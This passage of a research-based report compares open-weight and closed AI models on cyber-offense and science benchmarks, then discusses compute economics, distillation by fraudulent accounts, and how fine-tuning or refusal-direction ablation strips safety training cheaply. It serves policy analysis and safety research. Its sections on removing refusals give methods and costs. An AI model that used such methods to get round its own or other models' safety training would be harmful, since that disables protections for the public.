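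The two institutes did not give a lag in months for Kimi K3, and any single figure would be misleading. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, on 7 April, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Judged by the first completed run, the lag was therefore about three and a half months. But one success in ten is far fewer than six or seven, and Kimi K3 had not yet reached the top level on ExploitBench.

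The assessment was also preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 reaches the top level

An open-weight model achieved full exploits on ExploitBench within weeks. Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026, against Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed on all 100.

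Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that attackers can now get models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their choice of tests deserves some scrutiny. Their figures are also hard to reconcile with those from AISI and CAISI. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the strongest closed models in the joint assessment achieved full code execution on about half of the tasks. The testers must have used different conditions or counted success differently. Still, Anthropic tested both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview itself, and their near tie makes a large difference in ability on this benchmark unlikely.

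CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, dated 16 October, Barry estimates a longer lag, finding that GLM-5.3's scores match those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

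Barry's figure comes from Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which applies the method of the general index to cyber benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the index as combining about fifteen benchmarks, including ExploitBench, AISI's narrow tasks and two of AISI's ranges. Most of the fifteen test how well a model builds exploits. A model that is unusually good at exploiting V8 can therefore tie with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and still be well behind it on the index. The date used to count the lag may also explain some of the difference from CAISI, because GLM-5.3 was about two months old when Epoch AI published its estimate.

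| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
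| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber evaluation | Not given | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | Not given | 6–7 months |

The cyber lag Epoch AI found is longer than its general average of four months, but about the same as the six months it gets with the strict rule. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lags less in cyber than in general. The evaluators therefore disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in other areas, and the difference is probably small.

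*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Starting from a fix should be easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows roughly where the flaw is, but the attacks would still have worked on ordinary people's computers.

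### Why the lag is longer for long attacks

An attack with many steps magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose a model gets through each step with probability *p*, and a failure at any step ends the attack. It then completes all *n* steps with probability

*pⁿ*

The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model with a probability *p* = 0.93 of completing each step would complete about one run in ten, as Kimi K3 did. Raising *p* by less than six percentage points, to 0.987, would let it complete about two runs in three, like the best closed models.

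Real attacks are less uniform than this. With these values of *p*, the average run would end at about step 12 for the weaker model and step 26 for the stronger one, but the actual averages were 17 and 28.5. The models evidently completed many of the early steps easily and failed at harder ones later.

This calculation explains why the gap in scores is large, but not why the lag in months is longer, because the older closed models had to get through the same 32 steps. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, so it should have matched it on the range as well. GLM-5.2 may have been slightly less reliable than Opus 4.6, but by too little to show up in 70 short tasks. Or it may have lacked something that only long attacks require, such as keeping track of a plan over millions of tokens or recovering from a failed attempt. AISI could not tell from the runs whether a model stalled because it lacked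 the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long operation.

The difference between four and seven months may also be smaller than it seems. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so matching only the earlier model adds about three months to the lag. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so a single difficult step could account for the whole difference. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, partly because it has fewer ranges.

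Short tests can understate the lag once the best models score near the maximum. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why some people at first saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The difference became clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench, where the top scores were not yet near the maximum.

Tests from November 2026 show a similar pattern to AISI's. The Israeli security firm A Security built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and gave each model it tested the same 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, as did Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. None of the models could have seen these applications in training. But A Security's software had already divided the work into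 small pieces, and the test included no Anthropic models.

The testing company Vals had models carry out longer attacks on simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, met about 81% of the goals, and a DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where a model had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 goals in that scenario and DeepSeek's met 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a report in WIRED. A DeepSeek run cost $2 to $3 and an OpenAI run $17 to $46, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model several times for the price of one OpenAI run. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

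Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar weakness in GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test, but the two sets of attacks were not identical, according to The Straits Times. Closed models can also do badly at long attacks. On another Irregular benchmark, which scores complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 37% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 17%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never succeeded. Epoch AI collected these benchmark figures from the developers.

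Finding a flaw may be easier for open-weight models than exploiting one. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found is much easier than searching a large program for it. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June, no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to compare the best models. The cyber lags measured in months therefore reflect exploiting flaws and attacking networks more than finding flaws.

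### How a short lag can go with total failure

An open-weight model can be only four months behind closed models and still fail all of the hardest tasks, if those models also failed them four months earlier.

Kimi K3 was in roughly this position. Epoch AI notes, citing Anthropic's tests, that models before Mythos Preview could rarely achieve arbitrary code execution. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its release immediately widened the capability gap but hardly changed the lag.

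A score of zero also doesn't rule out some ability, since a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 41 tasks. Total failure can turn into occasional success quickly. GLM-5.3 succeeded 12% of the time in Anthropic's test a few weeks after Kimi K3's zero, so anyone planning defences around that zero would have had very little time to act on it.

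Closed models have since moved on to harder targets. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a well-secured simulated network, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

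The result does not mean either model could break into any well-defended company. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work in the simulation. A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. It reported no result for an open-weight model, so the lag at this level is unknown. An open-weight model no better than GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably fail every time, as Kimi K3 failed on the hardest part of ExploitBench.

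### Biology and chemistry

The most direct comparison in biology dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model. It trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It separately trained the model on hacking challenges.

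The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so gpt-oss was at least three and a half months behind on those tests. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its release was safe, but its method is better suited to open weights than an ordinary evaluation is, because it measures what a determined person could turn the model into.

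The comparison is too old to be strong evidence about current models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a much newer model than o3. On FrontierScience, which has olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and Mythos Preview scored 83%, each give or take about three points. GPQA Diamond has become too easy to show much of a lag.

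A model that answers science questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but did not measure whether the answers were correct.

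## Why is the lag only months, and could it grow?

The companies behind the best open-weight models stay within months of the leaders with far less compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The smaller companies keep up partly because every capability takes less compute to reproduce over time, and partly because they learn from the leaders, in some cases by training on the output of the leaders' models. The lag could grow if the smaller companies run short of chips, if closed developers hold back more of their models, or if the best open-weight developers stop publishing theirs.

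### Cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs let followers catch up without removing the leader's advantage. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from spending *i* dollars on training compute as

*p* = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*))

Here *fₕ* converts dollars into computing operations, and *fₐ* converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *fₕ* and better algorithms improve *fₐ*. Together they can greatly reduce the cost of training. A program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

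Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such savings. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developer with the largest budget can reach a level no one has reached before. By the time a smaller company can afford to match last year's best model, the leader has usually built a better one.

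The model gives no lag in months, but a few assumptions are enough to get one. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's training compute, both budgets grow by a factor *s* each year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, when (*gs*)*ᴸ* = *R*, so

*L* = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *s*)

The lag stays constant as long as *R*, *g* and *s* do. It grows only with the logarithm of *R*, so a hundredfold advantage in compute would produce only twice the lag of a tenfold advantage.

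In practice *R* changes. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to pull further ahead when they raise their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best algorithms secret. They expect the gap to shrink where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on that task can no longer produce a useful lead.

The access effect concerns developers who train their own models. Once one of them publishes its weights, everyone else gets the capability without paying for training. The open-weight lag therefore depends on how much the most capable developer willing to publish can afford to spend on training. That may be far more than a typical user could afford.

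### How fast do compute requirements fall?

Estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the low figure, which covers pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, from 2012 to 2023. Hardware is also getting cheaper, so each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation every year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts *g* at about 6. Its method separates the benefit of more compute from the benefit of better methods. Within a family such as Meta's Llama 2, the models differ in size but share their algorithms and data, so comparing them shows how much capability *k* each unit of (the logarithm of) compute adds. The remaining improvement at the frontier, Δ*b* per year, must then come from better methods, and

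*g* = e^(Δ*b*/*k*) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to *k*. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it selects the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate the yearly fall. The median estimate is 16 and a weighted average is about 60, but individual estimates range from 2 to about 30,000, and some of the lines run through only two models. The paper's forecast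 for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result was mostly due to two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. According to the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author left both out and still got a median of 16, though the average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers train newer models harder towards the benchmarks. He agrees that 3 is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

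The two studies also measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models, while MIRI's estimate includes everything that made later models cheaper, including distillation, so it is closer to what a follower experiences. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess between the two, 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

The next table applies the formula to a tenfold disadvantage in compute, assuming both budgets grow fourfold a year. Compute for the largest training runs has grown at roughly that pace since 2010.

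| Estimate | *g* per year | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (range 1–50) | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 (80% interval 2–50) | 7.5 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 6.5 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 5 months |

These lags are close to the measured ones, which are mostly between three and ten months. This only weakly supports the model, because MIRI's figures come from observing later AI models catch up and so partly measure the lag itself. The tenfold disadvantage is also uncertain. Anthropic's spending covers much more than training. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, but its figure for o1 is a guess.

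Developers with very small budgets probably gain less than these numbers suggest. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from a research group at MIT, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains up to the 2025 frontier to innovations that save more compute the larger the model is. The main one was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the group's experiments, it cut the compute needed 6-fold for a tiny model and 26-fold for one trained with 30 times as much compute. A company like DeepSeek trains models large enough to get most of this benefit, but a university department may not.

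### Copying, hiring and buying

Followers also save money because they don't have to discover everything themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a closed developer introduces a new kind of model, such as one that reasons before it answers, and other developers work out how to build it. The paper finds that open-weight models catch up twice as fast with each cycle. An updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, a closed model from the start of the same cycle as Claude Opus 4.5, so whether the lag halved depends on the models compared.

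A follower doesn't always need a detailed description of a system to imitate it. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, knowing little more than the outline of its design. Closed developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

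It is less clear that staff moving between companies helps the followers. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leading companies can also copy the methods that open-weight developers publish. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could get most of the answers by copying.

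Followers can buy some of what they need. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that American data companies sell Chinese developers training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and is scored automatically. Lambert suspects that American developers use many of the same environments. He says the size of this trade is very uncertain.

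Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's underlying model more of this later training, with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Z.ai therefore had a model that could build exploits GLM-5.2 could not, about two months after GLM-5.2 and without training a new model from scratch.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

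| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek examples for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers to guide a model's training. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and it redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Because Anthropic does not sell access in China, the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary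 customers.

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and traces of the infrastructure behind them, and that industry partners backed this up in some cases. Outsiders cannot check this. Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output, according to Just Security. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable for Kimi K3.

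It is much harder to say how much distillation contributes than whether it happens. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on distillation, but gives no measurement. The company also supports export controls on chips, and it uses the claim to argue that Chinese models' rapid progress does not show the controls have failed.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it saved severalfold in pre-training compute as measured on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the test. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

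Even a modest saving would shorten the lag a lot. A threefold saving, for example, would make a tenfold disadvantage in compute act like a 3.3-fold one. With *g* = 6, the estimate that excludes distilled models, the formula then gives a lag of four and a half months instead of almost nine.

The benefit probably varies a lot between developers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models. Assuming the same 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's own requests to Claude total only 1.5 billion tokens. Anthropic may have missed some requests, and grades can be more useful than their length suggests, but these requests alone cannot explain most of DeepSeek's progress.

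Lambert doesn't consider distillation the major factor. A developer cannot distil the environments in which a model learns by trial and error, or the systems for running them at scale, and Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3 to that kind of training. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but poor at building exploits, since Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and a distiller would collect few answers to them. That may be right about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on building exploits a few weeks later, so blocking such answers won't keep followers from learning the skill for long.

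### What could make the lag grow

American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has said that it may be widening. But Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia GB300 chips.

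By the formula, chip shortages lengthen the lag slowly at first. Doubling the leader's compute advantage from tenfold to twentyfold would lengthen the lag by 30%. A follower whose compute stopped growing would fall behind much faster. With *g* = 10 it would be 12 months behind, and if the leader's compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would fall another seven months behind every year. The lag could also grow if leading developers get more out of their compute by having their best models do research, which Epoch AI expects to make a real difference within a few years.

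Holding back closed models could lengthen the lag too, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. The published figures would not show this, because most count from public release. Delaying a release therefore shrinks a developer's measured lead even as its real lead grows. Lambert thinks this delay is the largest reason Chinese models appear to keep up, as OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model and Z.ai probably takes days. The delay is not new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5.

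Open-weight developers can also change their minds about publishing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Meta still planned to offer open versions eventually, and it published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August, as the Hindustan Times reported. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu became more open, publishing ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1.

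One developer's decision to withhold a model's weights changes the lag only if nobody else publishes an equally good model. The lag stayed short despite Muse Spark because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek kept publishing. If all the Chinese developers had stopped before their latest releases, Raschka's count for early December would probably have been close to Amazon Ergo's 177 days, almost twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93. A few companies' business plans may therefore affect the lag as much as the price of compute does, and those plans can change much faster.

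### Who can run the largest models?

Home computers usually can't run the largest published models, because a machine normally has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. In a common compressed format, each weight takes half a byte, so GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion weights, would need about 375 gigabytes, plus working space. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the most powerful graphics cards for home computers, has 32 gigabytes. Kimi K3 is about three times the size of GLM-5.3 and needs a cluster of data-centre chips.

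In August 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of up to a year for consumer hardware. The range was 6 to 12 months for one RTX 5090, a card costing about $2,500, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models shows no update to this finding by the end of October 2026. Mozilla's comparison from September is newer, but its points do not convert directly to months.

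Distillation helps small models too, up to a point. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. A distilled version with 32 billion weights, which fits on a good home graphics card when compressed, scored 62.1%. The version with 7 billion weights scored 49.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

But most people who use a large open-weight model don't buy the hardware. They pay a hosting company such as Fireworks, which processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A host can monitor its customers and block requests much as a closed developer can, but a customer who dislikes one host's rules can look for another. Someone who rents servers and installs the model themselves avoids a host's monitoring and blocking, although Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could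 verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity.

The hardware barrier is also falling. GLM-5.3, which is a third the size of Kimi K3, built full exploits within weeks of Kimi K3 failing to do so.

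## How does fine-tuning remove a model's safety training?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it leaves most of what the model knows in the weights. A little further training can therefore stop the refusals while leaving the model's other abilities almost intact. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, this further training cost less than $200, and in one case it was free. Teaching a model dangerous skills it doesn't already have is a separate and usually much harder task.

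### Why a little training is enough

Late in a model's training, developers teach it to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. If the text it learned from earlier explained how viruses spread or how software fails, the model has probably already learned some of that information. It can learn to refuse without forgetting any of it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* how little a model has to change to appear safe. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, the version without safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% with no change to its weights. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that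 text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions.

Safety training can therefore look successful even if it changes little beyond the first few words. To test whether this happens, Qi and colleagues compared the base and safety-trained versions of two models on the same harmful answers. At each token, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed. The predictions differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that.

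A simple formula shows why this makes refusals fragile:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Refusal training mainly lowers the chance that a model begins to comply with a harmful request. Suppose a base model begins compliantly 80% of the time and then continues harmfully in 90% of those cases, so 72% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts compliant openings to 1% but the 90% stays the same, fewer than 1% of answers are harmful. But anyone who restores compliant openings to 80% brings harmful answers back to 72%.

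The usual training methods encourage this weakness. Models learn to refuse from examples that begin with a refusal, because people seldom write an answer that starts to help and then breaks off. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning, 22% after two weight updates, 76% after four and 88% after six.

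Standard safety training still had much the same weakness in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppresses unsafe wording 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, where the effect of standard training has usually faded. This helps when someone writes the opening of a harmful answer and has the model continue it, but fine-tuning is harder to defend against.

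### One direction inside the model

A model represents each token of text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction in this space along which harmful and harmless requests differed and on which refusals depended.

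Preventing a model from representing anything along that direction mostly stopped it from refusing, while pushing its internal state along the direction made it refuse harmless requests too. One model, asked about the physical benefits of yoga, replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues could also build the change into the weights permanently, without any training or examples of harmful answers. The change had little effect on the models' other abilities. The altered version of Alibaba's Qwen 72B complied with 78% of harmful requests on a standard test, up from 8.5%. The altered Llama 2 70B complied with 4% of the requests when given the cautious standing instructions that Meta supplied for every conversation, and with 63% when those instructions were removed. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out.

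The claim about a single direction turned out to be too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some were about safety, while others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

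In practice, though, the directions had nearly the same effect. Strengthening any of them made a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still declined 30 to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. The earlier, simpler account is accurate enough for someone who only wants to remove safety refusals.

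Other research suggests that a model can still recognise harm after it has stopped refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A prompt that suppresses the refusal may leave the representation of harmfulness in place. This fits the broader picture that removing refusals changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge.

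### What removal costs

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20, one of the lowest costs on record. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which didn't give customers access to the weights, to train the model on ten harmful examples. It then answered most harmful requests. They did the same with Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights they could download.

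The researchers tested each model on 330 requests from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5, the most harmful. The starting rates differ because the experiments used different standing instructions.

| Fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
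| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 examples that moderation tools did not flag (highest rate reached) | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 72.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| Ordinary questions about images | Not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

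OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop any of these attacks. But Qi and colleagues told the company about the attacks before publishing, so it could tighten the service for everyone. Meta had no comparable way to protect the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all refusals from a much larger model, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. LoRA is a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they reduced the model's refusals from 744 out of 783 harmful requests to 5. On 103 questions about copyright, which their training had not covered, the overall refusal rate was still only 1.9%.

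Fine-tuning did not measurably reduce the model's abilities. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense reasoning. Fine-tuning also prevented refusals far more reliably than a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around them. With a simple jailbreak, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35 to 55% of the time.

By 2024, removal had become cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and in 30 minutes with newer methods. The smaller Llama 3 8B cost nothing to alter because a free computing service was enough. The paper estimates that such work took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. The $2.50 figure is not quite comparable with the earlier $200, which also paid for producing the training examples.

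Only one person has to do the fine-tuning. *Badllama 3* notes that the result can be an add-on of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the model can attach to it. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to train anything, because others have already published altered versions of many open-weight models.

Today's largest open-weight models are about ten to thirty times the size of Llama 3 70B, so fine-tuning them probably costs more. Even a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to only $250. The machines needed to hold such a model are a bigger obstacle, but anyone who wants to run the model has to rent or buy suitable machines anyway.

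### Have newer models become harder to alter?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that newer safety training does not stop fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had trained gpt-oss-120b, which had been through the company's latest safety training, to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did as well as before on the science test GPQA. Some of OpenAI's strongest engineers designed the attack, but people with much less expertise had removed refusals from older models just as easily. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) seriously weakened the refusals of all 21 open-weight models in their main test, while lowering each model's score on a general benchmark by at most 10%.

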